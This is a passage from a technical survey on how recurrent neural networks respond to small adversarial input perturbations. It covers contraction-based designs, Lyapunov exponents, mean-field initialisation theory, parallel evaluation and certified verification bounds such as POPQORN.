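| Predicting the next character (bits, lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

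The stability constraint barely reduced the basic network's performance, but it removed much of the LSTM's advantage in language modelling. Miller and Hardt call this gap illusory because the unconstrained LSTMs also contracted on the data. They used gradient ascent to look for pairs of states that stay far apart, and found that the character model contracts over blocks of about 80 steps and the word model over blocks of about 100. This suggests that their condition for LSTMs is stricter than necessary. However, contraction on the data gives weaker protection against attacks, because an attacker can choose inputs outside the data and a change can still grow within a block of 80 steps.

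The tasks also favour short memory. All four need a prediction at every step, which usually depends most on nearby elements, whereas a sequence classifier may depend on an element hundreds of steps back. In Miller and Hardt's experiments, training on short excerpts of the chorales even gave unstable networks an advantage, and the best networks stretched some distances by a factor of about 3.5 per step. With longer excerpts, that factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared.

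### Designs that encourage stability

Erichson and colleagues wanted a network that forgets slowly but does not amplify changes. Their Lipschitz RNN follows a differential equation, which in its simplest numerical form becomes

h_t = h_(t-1) + Δ [A h_(t-1) + tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)]

where Δ is a small time step. The linear term can pull two states together while the tanh term pushes them apart. If all eigenvalues of (A + Aᵀ)/2 are at most −a, the pull is at least a times the distance between the states. The push is at most ‖W‖ times that distance, so in continuous time the states converge whenever a > ‖W‖.

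To keep the pull weak, they construct A from a freely trained matrix M:

A = (1 − β)(M + Mᵀ) + β(M − Mᵀ) − γI

The part M − Mᵀ only rotates the state, −γI shrinks it, and β sets how much growth or decay the remaining part can add. W has the same form. Training does not enforce a > ‖W‖, and Erichson and colleagues say the weights may leave the stable region. The name refers to the limited slope of tanh and does not mean the whole network has a small gain.

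The robustness tests used images of handwritten digits, presented as 98 steps of eight pixels. Projected gradient descent attacks an image by taking repeated small steps along the gradient while keeping the total change within a limit. Under this attack, the Lipschitz RNN classified 93.0% of images correctly, compared with 88.5% for a similar network without the linear term. Under a version of DeepFool that limits the change to each pixel, the figures were 54.1% and 44.5%. Both attacks ran for only seven iterations, so longer ones might have succeeded more often.

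Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the same equation but added random noise to the hidden state during training and removed it afterwards. Noise ξ at step s moves the final state by about P(T,s)ξ. Averaged over the noise, the first-order effect on the loss is zero, but a second-order effect remains:

½ E[ξᵀ P(T,s)ᵀ H P(T,s) ξ]

Here E is the average and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the final state. Minimising the average loss therefore penalises large Jacobian products in directions where the loss is curved. The curvature of the update adds a further term, which is negligible for small time steps. The penalty weakens once the network is very confident, because the usual classification loss is then almost flat.

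Lim and colleagues also give a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the network assigns to a different class. The bound is a score gap divided by a constant times the sum, over all steps, of the largest possible Jacobian-product norms. If those norms are all about 1, as in an orthogonal network, the sum grows with sequence length, so the guaranteed distance shrinks.

The next table gives their results for digits presented one pixel at a time, in 784 steps. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, and the column headings give its strength. The exponential RNN has an orthogonal recurrent matrix, and the coRNN consists of coupled oscillators. The antisymmetric RNN uses W = M − Mᵀ − γI without a separate linear term. The noisy RNN is the version with the stronger noise.

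| | No attack | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric RNN | 97.5% | 79.4% | 24.7% | 11.4% | 10.2% |
| Exponential RNN | 96.7% | 94.5% | 59.3% | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| coRNN | 99.1% | 97.5% | 85.5% | 55.9% | 35.1% |
| Lipschitz RNN | 99.2% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 58.9% | 37.1% |
| Noisy RNN | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 86.8% | 70.6% |

The orthogonal network's steep decline fits the prediction that small changes to every element can add up over the whole sequence, but the networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate this effect. The antisymmetric network's results show why it is risky to control eigenvalues instead of norms. Without the γ term, its continuous-time Jacobian has purely imaginary eigenvalues, which correspond to rotation without growth. But a numerical step of size Δ multiplies the size of a change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue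 iμ by √(1 + Δ²μ²), which is greater than 1. If Δμ is 0.1, this alone gives a 49-fold increase over 784 steps unless γ offsets it. The varying slopes of tanh can cause further growth.

Noise training made the largest difference and hardly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. It also helped with 140-step heart recordings, where strong random noise reduced the noisy RNN's accuracy from 97.7% to 92.6% and the exponential RNN's from 97.4% to 76.7%. Lim and colleagues prove that noise proportional to the state can stabilise an otherwise unstable network. The theorem applies to the network while that noise is present, so it does not guarantee that the network is stable in use, when the noise is turned off.

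### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Keeping weight matrices stable during training is awkward because the average of two stable matrices can be unstable. Manchester and colleagues give the example of a matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both have a spectral radius of 0.5, but their average has a spectral radius of 1.25.

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, avoid the problem by constructing the weights so that every setting of the trainable parameters gives a contracting network. Up to a change of letters, the network is

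h_t = A h_(t-1) + B₁ w_t + B₂ x_t + b

w_t = σ(D w_t + C₁ h_(t-1) + D₂ x_t + b′)

where σ is a function such as tanh. The vector w_t appears on both sides of the second equation, so the network has to find an equilibrium at each step. This allows one step to contain a whole deep network. If D has entries only below its diagonal, the network can compute the coordinates of w_t one after another without a search.

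Contraction here requires a certain matrix built from the weights to be positive definite, meaning that it is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues. Revay and colleagues take any matrix X, form XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity, which is always positive definite, and read the weights off its blocks. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust X freely. A similar construction guarantees a chosen gain γ, in the sense that for any two input sequences

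√(Σ‖change in output_t‖²) ≤ γ √(Σ‖δ_t‖²)

This bound suits attacks with a single Euclidean budget shared across the whole sequence. If each element instead has its own limit ε, the bound on the change in the last output becomes γε√T, which grows with the sequence length T, while the contraction bound stays constant.

In one test, the networks predicted the vibrations of an F-16 fighter jet on the ground from the signal that shook its wing. For each network, Revay and colleagues searched for the pair of inputs with the largest gain. The results below are for networks with the simpler form of D:

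| Guaranteed gain | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | no set limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain found | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Prediction error | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% |

For the stricter limits, the search found gains nearly as large as the guaranteed limit, so the guarantee is not much larger than the true gain. Contraction itself did not reduce accuracy here, as the equilibrium network with no set limit predicted slightly better than an LSTM of similar size. However, keeping the gain low almost doubled the error. In an attack with a total size below 0.05, two equilibrium networks had gains of 8.6 and 37, while the unconstrained LSTM and basic RNN had gains in the hundreds, up to 980. These are regression results, and in a classifier the effect of a given gain would also depend on the margin.

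### Sensitive weights and misleading gradients

A network can be insensitive to its inputs but very sensitive to its weights. Zucchet and Orvieto call this the curse of memory, because the sensitivity to weights grows as the network remembers for longer. If the one-number network receives a constant input of 1, its state settles at 1/(1 − w). Raising w from 0.9 to 0.901 increases the state by 1%, but raising it from 0.99 to 0.991 increases it by 11%. Both networks are stable, and the effect of the last input element on the state is 1 in each.

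Orthogonal matrices do not remove this problem. If the angle by which a network rotates its state is wrong by 0.001 radians per step, the trace of an element 784 steps back is off by 45 degrees. Zucchet and Orvieto recommend a diagonal recurrent matrix, where each weight affects only one eigenvalue and a designer can adjust the training step for each. In a full matrix, every weight typically affects all the eigenvalues. Even with a diagonal matrix, the angle of a complex eigenvalue is still difficult to learn, because the parametrisation that would keep its sensitivity constant makes learning worse.

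The objection concerns training and errors in stored weights, and it does not invalidate the contraction bound. An attacker who changes only the input leaves the weights fixed, and the bound holds for any weights that satisfy the constraint. The objection matters more when someone compresses a trained network. If rounding the weights raises λ from 0.99 to 0.991, the limit on the summed gain rises from 100 to 111.

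Another objection is that stable networks may look robust only because their gradients mislead the attacker, as in the obfuscated-gradient defences of the previous section. Zakwan and colleagues studied neural ODEs, which transform an image by following a differential equation. They penalised violations of contraction during training, which raised average test accuracy by up to 34% under noise and up to 30% under adversarial attack. But contraction also shrinks the gradients that attacks rely on, and saturation can shrink them much further.

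In the contracting network h_t = tanh(0.9h_(t-1) + x_t), the gradient can greatly overstate the change an attacker needs. If every input is 3, the state settles at 0.999, where the slope is only 0.0016. Extrapolating from that slope suggests that the last input must change by about 610 to bring the state to zero, but a change of 3.9 is enough. The contraction bound is correct but conservative, since it guarantees only that any successful change must be at least 0.999.

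A proof of contraction therefore answers the objection, because it covers finite changes and does not depend on any attack. Results under random noise also help because noise does not use gradients, but they are weak evidence about the worst case. Networks whose design or training only encourages stability still need stronger tests. For example, the penalty of Zakwan and colleagues checks contraction only at states reached during training, so an altered image could lead to states where contraction fails. For these networks, and for the Lipschitz and noisy RNNs, gradient-free searches would show how much of the measured robustness is real.

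### Sharper conditions in 2026

A condition that is too strict excludes useful networks, as the results for stable LSTMs suggest. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, derived less restrictive conditions from the fact that tanh, the logistic function and the rectifier never decrease. Their slopes therefore lie between 0 and 1, whereas earlier conditions also allowed slopes down to −1. For slopes between −1 and 1, the new analysis leads back to the condition that Yildiz and colleagues gave in 2012, that some rescaling of the coordinates brings the norm of W below 1. For slopes between 0 and 1, it is enough to find a positive definite matrix P and a positive diagonal matrix Q such that the block matrix with rows

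(−λ²P, WᵀQ) and (QW, P − 2Q)

has no positive eigenvalues. The network then contracts with factor λ when √(vᵀPv) measures the length of a difference v.

For example, let W have rows (0.9, 0.45) and (−0.45, −0.9). Its norm is 1.35, and no rescaling of the two coordinates lowers it, so the 2012 condition fails. But the new condition holds with λ = 0.9 if Q is the identity and P has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If two states differ by a in one coordinate and b in the other, the distance that shrinks is √(a² + ab + b²). The ordinary distance between them may grow at first, but by a factor of at most 1.73.

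Networks that run in continuous time can contract with an even wider range of weight matrices. A single unit that follows dh/dt = −h + tanh(wh + x) contracts for every w below 1, even −10, whereas the update h_t = tanh(wh_(t-1) + x_t) requires w to lie between −1 and 1. Simulating the continuous unit with w = −10 can lose the contraction unless the time steps are shorter than about 0.18. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), a longer version of the work, Gokhale and colleagues show that their conditions are optimal for symmetric weight matrices.

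Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, presented a contracting version of the gated recurrent unit (GRU). It corrected the position estimates of a mobile robot, using readings from its wheels and motion sensors. On data from 27 kilometres of driving in four buildings, the contracting GRU was more accurate than an ordinary one, and its results varied much less over five training runs.

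Their theory also shows why faster forgetting does not always reduce sensitivity to noise. A gain κ sets how fast the network runs, and old disturbances fade at a rate proportional to κ. But the network must also infer quantities that its sensors do not measure directly, such as speed from a series of positions. If this requires ℓ derivatives of the measurements, the bound on the error from persistent noise grows as κ^ℓ. For ℓ = 3, doubling κ multiplies that bound by eight. In simulations of an oscillator with ℓ = 3, the error fell until κ reached about 2 and then rose again, even without added noise, because the final layers had to decode a more sensitive representation.

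Andrieu and colleagues also found that the ordinary GRU had learned to contract. When they started two copies in different states and gave them the same inputs, the distance between the states shrank rapidly in all 20 trials. They conclude that the network forgets its initial state under any input, but 20 trials cannot establish this for inputs an attacker chooses to keep the states apart.

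## 2018 to 2026: measuring how fast perturbations grow in random and trained networks

A contraction bound holds for every input, but most trained networks have no such bound. One can still measure how fast small changes grow or shrink as these networks run. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, their average growth rate, which is positive in a chaotic network. Mathematicians had proved the main theorems about Lyapunov exponents by the end of the 1960s. From 2018, machine-learning researchers used these exponents and related averages to study the recurrent networks they trained.

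### Growth rates of matrix products

The largest Lyapunov exponent of a recurrent network is the limit, as T grows, of

(1/T) log ‖P(T,0)‖

where P(T,0) is the Jacobian product over the whole sequence and log is the natural logarithm. With an exponent of 0.05, a small change in the fastest-growing direction doubles about every 14 steps.

In 1960 Furstenberg and Kesten proved that this limit exists for random matrices whose statistics stay the same over time, under mild conditions, and that almost every sequence of such matrices gives the same value. In 1968 Oseledets extended the result to the other directions. A network with N state coordinates has N exponents, which together are called the Lyapunov spectrum. Over a long sequence, the i-th largest singular value of the Jacobian product grows roughly as e^(λ_i T), where λ_i is the i-th largest exponent.

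If every step has the same Jacobian, the largest exponent is the logarithm of its spectral radius. If the Jacobians vary between steps, their individual spectral radii do not determine the exponent. In the alternating rectifier network described earlier, the largest exponent is log 2, or 0.69, although every Jacobian has a spectral radius of 0.

In 1988, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers applied these ideas to large continuous-time tanh neural networks with no input and independent Gaussian weights of variance g²/N. In the limit of large N, all activity dies out when g is below 1, and the network is chaotic when g is above 1. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) computed full spectra for the same networks in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, and give the largest exponent just above the threshold as about (g − 1)²/2. For g = 1.2 that is 0.02, so a small difference doubles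 about every 35 time units.

### Computing the exponents

Computing the exponents directly from the definition, by multiplying all the Jacobians and then taking singular values, fails on a computer. Suppose a network has two exponents, 0.1 and −0.5. The ratio between the corresponding singular values grows as e^(0.6T) and exceeds 10^16 after about 60 steps, while ordinary floating-point numbers hold only about 16 significant digits. From then on, rounding errors in the growing direction are larger than the smaller singular value. Over longer sequences, the entries of the product may also become too large or too small to store.

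The standard algorithm avoids this by restoring perpendicular directions as it goes:

1. Run the network until its state has settled into typical behaviour, and choose a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1, such as the identity.
2. At each step, compute the per-step Jacobian J_t and multiply Q by it.
3. Factor the result as QR, where the new Q again has perpendicular unit columns and R is upper triangular with positive diagonal entries.
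4. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry R_ii to the i-th running total, and continue with the new Q.
5. Divide each total by the number of steps.

R_11 is the factor by which the step stretches the first column. R_22 is the length of the second column after subtracting its component along the first, so R_11 R_22 is the factor by which the step changes the area of the parallelogram they span. Areas grow at the rate λ_1 + λ_2, and the same reasoning extends to volumes and the remaining exponents. To save time, one can skip the factorisation at most steps, as long as the columns don't become too nearly parallel in between.

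Because the algorithm keeps only the diagonal of R, it can miss temporary growth in a finite sequence. Suppose the non-normal matrix B has rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), and Q starts as the identity. B is already upper triangular, so Q never changes and R equals B at every step. Both estimates therefore stay at log 0.9, or −0.105. Yet ten steps of B stretch some vectors nearly twentyfold, an average rate of +0.30 per step, because of the off-diagonal 5 that the algorithm discards.

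### Random networks at the boundary between decay and growth

Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs*, asked which initial weights let a network learn from distant inputs. Their mean-field theory replaces sums over many units with averages, which become exact as the network gets wider. Each entry of W is an independent Gaussian number with variance σ_w²/N, and the central quantity is the mean squared singular value of the per-step Jacobian:

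χ = σ_w² × average of φ'(a)²

χ is the average, over all directions, of the squared factor by which one step stretches a small change. Over T steps, the mean squared singular value of the product is χ^T, so a change in a random direction typically grows or shrinks by a factor of χ^(T/2). The boundary between decay and growth is χ = 1. For a wide random network, the largest Lyapunov exponent is half the logarithm of χ.

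The same χ governs memory. Suppose two sequences differ at first and then continue identically. If χ is below 1, the similarity between the two states approaches 1 exponentially, over a time scale of

τ = −1/log χ

For example, τ is about 50 steps when χ = 0.98. To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues trained networks to identify a handwritten digit from an image given as the first input, followed by 10 to 1,000 random inputs. The theory assumes a fresh random W at every step. When the networks also had separate weights at each step, the longest sequences they could learn closely matched τ. With one shared W, as in a real recurrent network, the agreement was only qualitative.

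The basic network retains information for long only if σ_w is close to a critical value and the two sequences being compared have matching later inputs. If their inputs keep differing, their states never become identical and the critical point disappears, so input noise limits how long the network can retain information.

Gates widen the usable range. Chen and colleagues studied a simple gated network with the update

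h_t = u_t ⊙ h_(t-1) + (1 − u_t) ⊙ x̃_t

where x̃_t is a transformed input element and the gate u_t lies between 0 and 1. A large positive bias in the gate pushes u_t towards 1, and χ then approaches 1 whatever the inputs and almost whatever the weights. If the bias dominates the gate, a bias of 4 gives a time scale of about 28 steps and a bias of 6 about 200. In the digit experiment, the gated network learned long sequences over a much wider range of settings than the basic one, with a tenth of the training steps.

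Because of the factor 1 − u_t, the state is a weighted average of the inputs when the gate u is constant, so the effects of all input elements on a coordinate add up to at most 1, however long the sequence. But the effect of any single element shrinks too. With a bias of 6 and 400 steps, a first element of size 1 changes the final state by only 0.0009. An attacker who may change every element can cancel that with changes of about 0.0015 each. A longer memory therefore does not raise the total gain here, but a decision that depends on one early element is still vulnerable to small changes spread over the sequence.

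The average χ also does not show how growth differs between directions. In a very wide linear network with Gaussian weights and χ = 1, the largest singular value of the Jacobian product is, by random matrix theory, 2 after one step and about 17 after 100, while the mean square of the singular values stays at 1. An attacker may be able to use the direction with the largest gain. An orthogonal W keeps every singular value at 1, and Chen and colleagues use the term dynamical isometry for networks whose Jacobian product has singular values close to 1. On images read in 196 steps, a basic network that started at χ = 1 reached 90% accuracy after 750 updates, while one with an ordinary starting point took more than 16,000.

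In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs*, Gilboa, Chang and colleagues (2019) extended the theory to the main gated designs. They proved for this class that the mean squared singular value equals the factor that governs memory when the inputs are identical. Networks could learn a digit followed by noise for up to a few multiples of the predicted time scale. Very small recurrent weights with a strongly positive forget-gate bias approximately satisfy their conditions. LSTMs initialized this way learned sequences on which the usual initialization failed completely.

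A longer time scale was not always better. On small colour photographs read in 1,024 steps, the best LSTM had an initial time scale much shorter than the sequence. It classified 61.8% of the images correctly, compared with 58.8% for a standard LSTM. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that part of the sequence may contain enough information to classify the image. A network that starts at χ = 1 initially gives early and late elements similar influence, but they leave open whether these conditions persist during training. Neither group measured robustness to attack.

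### Input can suppress chaos

The 1988 networks received no input, but a sequence classifier receives input at every step. Engelken and colleagues fed networks random noise and compared trajectories that started in different states but received the same noise. As the noise became stronger, the largest Lyapunov exponent fell and eventually became negative. All the trajectories then converged to a single path determined by the input, although the activity still looked irregular.

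They identify two causes. Strong input pushes units to where tanh is nearly flat, so the Jacobians shrink. Changing input also makes successive Jacobians less alike, so the directions that one step stretches are less likely to be stretched again by the next. In wide discrete-time networks, successive Jacobians are nearly uncorrelated anyway, which leaves the first cause. The equations of Chen and colleagues then give its size. The table is for a basic tanh network with σ_w² = 2 and no bias, where the input adds independent noise to the sum inside each unit:

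| Variance of the added noise | 0 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Largest exponent | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Typical size of a change after 100 steps, relative to its start | 150 | 0.025 | 0.00000002 |

All three columns use the same weights, so a network can look stable on loud recordings but amplify small changes in quiet ones. An attacker with a large enough perturbation budget could exploit this by cancelling part of the input, which would return the network to the conditions in the first column. A much smaller change elsewhere in the sequence could then grow.

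### Exponents of trained networks

Training changes a network's Lyapunov exponents. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic random network to produce a sine wave without input. After training, its largest exponent was zero, as expected for a stable cycle, which preserves small shifts in phase. On a second task, adjusting the whole weight matrix gave a more negative largest exponent than making only a restricted change to it. In random LSTMs without input, a larger forget-gate bias moved many exponents close to zero, which agrees with the long time scales that mean-field theory predicts.

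In *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020), Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues computed exponents while networks processed real data. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and the next frame of motion-capture recordings. For each network, they ran the QR algorithm on ten test sequences for 100 steps and averaged the ten spectra, which took about 4% as long as training. In the text experiment, the spectrum changed quickly during the first few passes through the training data and then stayed close to its final shape, so a designer could check it early in training with little computation.

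For inputs drawn from one unchanging distribution, the theory predicts the same exponents for almost every sequence, and Vogt and colleagues expect this to hold for ordinary text and sensor data too. But averaging the exponents of short sequences can hide exceptions. If nine sequences had an exponent of −0.05 and a tenth had 0.1, the average would be −0.035, even though a small change in the tenth sequence would grow about 22,000-fold over 100 steps.

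### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

A Lyapunov exponent is of limited use to a defender because it describes almost every input sequence rather than all of them, and an attacker can choose an exception. For example, with zero input, the single unit h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1) + x_t) settles at 0.96 or −0.96, where the exponent is about −1.8. An attacker who controls the inputs can instead hold the state near zero, where the derivative per step is 2 and the exponent is 0.69. A contraction bound rules out such cases because it caps the exponent for every input sequence.

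The exponent also describes infinitesimal changes, and the order in which one takes the limits matters. As Engelken and colleagues point out, one must shrink the initial difference to zero before letting the time go to infinity. In the opposite order the result for a chaotic network with bounded states would be zero, because a finite difference cannot outgrow the range of the states. Growth therefore stops after roughly

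(1/λ) log(Δ/ε)

steps, where ε is the initial difference, Δ is the largest difference the state allows and λ is a positive exponent. With λ = 0.05 and Δ = 1, a change of 0.01 reaches full size after about 92 steps and a change of 0.000001 after about 276. Beyond that point, a longer sequence no longer helps an attacker who changes one element. Before it, each extra 46 steps lets the attacker use a change ten times smaller.

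A negative exponent also does not guarantee that a finite perturbation will shrink. Engelken and colleagues report that trained networks often have several stable patterns of activity, each with negative exponents, and a large enough perturbation moves the state from one to another. The latching neuron of 1994 is the simplest example.

### Finite-time exponents and class boundaries

One can avoid the long-run average by measuring growth over the actual length of the computation, separately for each input x:

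λ(T, x) = (1/T) log (largest singular value of the derivative after T steps)

This finite-time exponent includes temporary growth and varies from input to input. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) mapped it for feedforward networks in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*. In these networks, layers correspond to time steps, each layer has its own weights, and the whole input enters at the first layer.

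In a task with two classes and two-dimensional inputs, the largest exponents formed ridges along the boundary between the classes. On a ridge, the direction of greatest stretching pointed across the boundary. Deeper networks had sharper ridges, but the total growth over all layers levelled off because training only requires the network to turn the gap between neighbouring examples of different classes into an output difference of about 1. Further stretching brings no benefit. The ridges faded as the layers became wider. A very wide network can separate the classes with its last layer alone, so the earlier layers don't need to stretch the boundary region.

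Storm and colleagues found the same pattern in a 16-layer network with 20 units per layer that classified handwritten digits. Exponents were small or negative for typical digits and larger for those the network tended to misclassify. They also followed an attack that gradually changed a 9 into a 4. The exponent was small at the start, rose as the image approached the decision boundary and fell again on the other side. A measurement at the original input would therefore have underestimated the sensitivity further along the attack's path.

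Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) worked out when such ridges must appear, also for feedforward classifiers, in *Dynamics to decision*. In their simplest case, two equally likely classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread σ in every direction, and their means are a distance d apart. The boundary lies halfway between the means. At a signed distance r from it, the correct probability of the second class is

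p = 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), with α = d/σ²

The length of the gradient of p is αp(1 − p), which peaks at α/4 on the boundary, so the probabilities have a ridge there. A network trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, computes p from a score, and the ideal score is αr. Its gradient has length α everywhere, so the score has no ridge, although it gives the same boundary. If training instead fits the score to targets of 1 and −1 by squared error, the ideal score is tanh(αr/2), which does have a ridge at that boundary.

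The smallest successful attack has size |r| for every α. Dividing the score αr by its gradient α gives exactly this distance, even though a larger α means a larger exponent. Probabilities give a worse estimate: at αr = 3, extrapolating p linearly to one half gives a distance of 10/α, more than three times the true 3/α. A large exponent therefore does not by itself mean that the boundary is near, and a small one may only be the result of saturation.

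With three or more classes, even the sensitivity of the probabilities may not peak on the boundary between classes. For three Gaussian classes whose means form an equilateral triangle, Panahi and colleagues prove that sensitivity peaks on the boundary between two classes only where each of the two has a probability above about 0.379. Closer to the point where all three classes meet, sensitivity is lower on the boundary than on either side. The direction of greatest stretching still points across the boundary, so an attacker could use it even where the amount of stretching is misleading.

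The hidden layers have a ridge only under further conditions, because they may stretch differences that don't affect the readout. In one example, the last hidden layer has two coordinates and the score uses only the first. At a distance of 1 from the boundary, the hidden layer stretches some changes by a factor of 2.04, but scales them by only 0.42 in the coordinate that the score uses. The recurrent spectra of Engelken and colleagues and of Vogt and colleagues also describe hidden states, so a positive exponent may correspond to a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. Multiplying the Jacobian product by the readout matrix before taking the norm would remove this ambiguity.

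Panahi and colleagues then trained two copies of a small pretrained network further, one with cross-entropy alone and one with added penalties that reduce invisible stretching. With cross-entropy alone, 924 of 4,813 test points had more hidden stretching than the nearest point of the boundary. With the penalties, only 6 did, and accuracy was nearly the same.

### Penalising growth during training

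Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) used finite-time exponents to train more robust classifiers in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*. In a neural ODE, time corresponds to depth in a feedforward network, and no new input elements arrive. They added to the training loss the average over examples of

γ max(λ, δ)

where λ is the largest finite-time exponent, δ is a threshold below which the penalty stays constant, and γ sets its strength.

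The penalty's effect depended strongly on the period over which they measured λ. A penalty on the whole computation, which lasted 10 time units, lowered the exponents almost everywhere but left the classification nearly unchanged, because the final linear layer scaled the smaller differences back up. A penalty on the first 2 time units, when most of the separation between classes developed, removed part of the ridge and widened the strip of low-confidence predictions around the boundary. Kuehn and Wöhrer report better robustness with the same accuracy. The shorter period also reduced the computation needed for training.

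The experiment used two-dimensional data in which the two classes form interlocking half-moons. A wider strip also does not necessarily make the boundary harder to reach. In the Gaussian example of Panahi and colleagues, lowering α widens the strip but leaves every point's distance to the boundary unchanged. An attack of the same size would still change the predicted class, though the new prediction would be less confident, which might make the attack easier to detect.

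### Decay also allows faster computation

Designers have a second reason, unrelated to attackers, to prefer negative exponents. A recurrent network normally computes its states one after another, which wastes the parallel hardware used for training. In *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) studied how to compute these states in parallel. They use "state space model" for any recurrence, including ordinary tanh networks.

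The method starts by guessing all T states at once. Each guessed state should equal the network's update of the guessed state before it, and the differences are the residuals. Each iteration, called a Gauss–Newton step, replaces the nonlinear recurrence with its linear approximation around the current guess and solves that for all states to get the next guess. Parallel hardware can solve a linear recurrence in a number of stages proportional to log T, so the method is fast if it needs few iterations.

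The number of rounds depends on the Jacobian product. An error at step s affects the state at step t through P(t,s), so in a chaotic network a very small residual early on can accompany a very large error later. Gonzalez and colleagues measure this effect by the smallest singular value of the matrix of residual derivatives, whose inverse has the products P(t,s) as its blocks. If the norms of these products follow e^(λ(t−s)) exactly, the smallest singular value for T = 1,000 is at least 0.095 when λ = −0.1 but at most 4 × 10^−44 when λ = 0.1.

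In tests on random tanh networks, the number of rounds rose sharply as the largest exponent crossed zero. The parallel method was about ten times faster than ordinary evaluation for networks with clearly negative exponents and about ten times slower for chaotic ones. It needed 30,000 rounds on the Lorenz system over 30,000 steps, compared with 3 for an observer of that system, which is a stable recurrence that reconstructs the state from partial measurements.

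Total computing time depends on more than the sign of the exponent. The theory allows the Jacobian products to exceed e^(λ(t−s)) by a constant factor, which covers temporary growth like that of the matrix B. Total computing time grows only as (log T)² if a related constant, which limits how far errors can grow before they shrink, does not increase with T. That constant can grow exponentially with T, but it stays small when the network contracts strongly enough.

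A network can also meet the requirement for speed and still be vulnerable to attack. Gonzalez and colleagues simulated a particle that moves randomly between two valleys. Small differences shrink inside each valley and grow on the ridge between them. Because the particle spends most of its time in the valleys, the largest exponent is slightly negative (−0.0145), and the parallel method converges quickly. Small changes would still grow if an attacker could steer the state onto the ridge.

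Two groups that trained recurrent networks with this method avoided the problem by making the networks contract. Gonzalez and colleagues report that Farsang and colleagues built contraction into the parametrisation, and that Danieli and colleagues limited the norms of the weight matrices and scaled the approach to a 7-billion-parameter language model.

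## 2019 to 2026: proving that no small perturbation changes the class

Gradients and Lyapunov exponents describe only very small changes. As we saw with the latching neuron, a larger change within the attacker's limit can succeed even when we would predict failure from the gradient. Computing the gradient at more points can still miss a steep region between them.

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the input alters the predicted class. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.25, the smallest successful perturbation is at most 0.25, and a certified radius of 0.02 proves that it is at least 0.02. A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, may fail to find one even when no attack exists.

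Contraction gives certificates for networks built to satisfy it. From 2019, researchers also developed verifiers for ordinary trained networks.

### Two lines around each activation

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, presented a verifier for basic RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. Its method is easiest to follow in a basic network with two steps, where the score of class j is

z_j = C_j φ(a_2), with a_2 = W φ(a_1) + U x_2 + b

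Here C_j is the row of the readout matrix for class j. The attacker may change each input element by up to ε. To find an upper bound on z_j, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. For each unit at each step, it computes an interval that contains the sum inside φ under every permitted perturbation.
2. Over that interval, it encloses φ between two straight lines, one above the curve and one below.
3. At step 2, it replaces φ by the upper line for units with a positive weight in C_j, and by the lower line for units with a negative weight. If D_2 is the diagonal matrix of the chosen slopes, the score is at most Λ_2 a_2 plus a constant, where Λ_2 = C_j D_2.
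4. It writes a_2 out in full. The bound is now linear in x_2, but it still contains φ(a_1), with weights Λ_2 W. The verifier again chooses a line for each unit according to the sign of its weight, which gives Λ_1 = Λ_2 W D_1.

The resulting bound is linear in both input elements:

z_j ≤ Λ_1 U x_1 + Λ_2 U x_2 + constant

The largest value that the right-hand side can reach under attack exceeds its value at the original input by ε(‖Λ_1 U‖_q + ‖Λ_2 U‖_q). For T steps, this term becomes

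ε Σ_s ‖Λ_s U‖_q

The subscript q denotes the dual norm, so q is 2 if the attacker's limit is Euclidean and 1 if it applies to each coordinate separately. If the attacker may change only one element, the sum reduces to that element's term. Exchanging the lines gives the lower bounds in the same way. The class is certified if the lower bound on its score is above the upper bound on every other score. Because the intervals depend on ε, the verifier finds the largest certifiable ε by trial, narrowing the range at each attempt.

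The coefficient of the first element is

Λ_1 U = C_j D_2 W D_1 U

while the exact derivative of the score with respect to that element is

C_j diag(φ'(a_2)) W diag(φ'(a_1)) U

The certificate thus contains a Jacobian product in which the slopes of the bounding lines replace the true slopes. As ε shrinks, the intervals narrow and, for a smooth φ, this product approaches the true Jacobian product.

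An LSTM cell also multiplies pairs of varying quantities, such as a gate and the cell's content. Ko and colleagues enclose each product between two planes, which they fit by gradient descent.

### Why the bounds loosen with length

The proof uses only the fact that each unit's output lies between its two lines. It therefore also covers an attacker who can move every unit's output anywhere between the lines at every step. No real attacker can do this, so covering this case makes the certified radius smaller than necessary.

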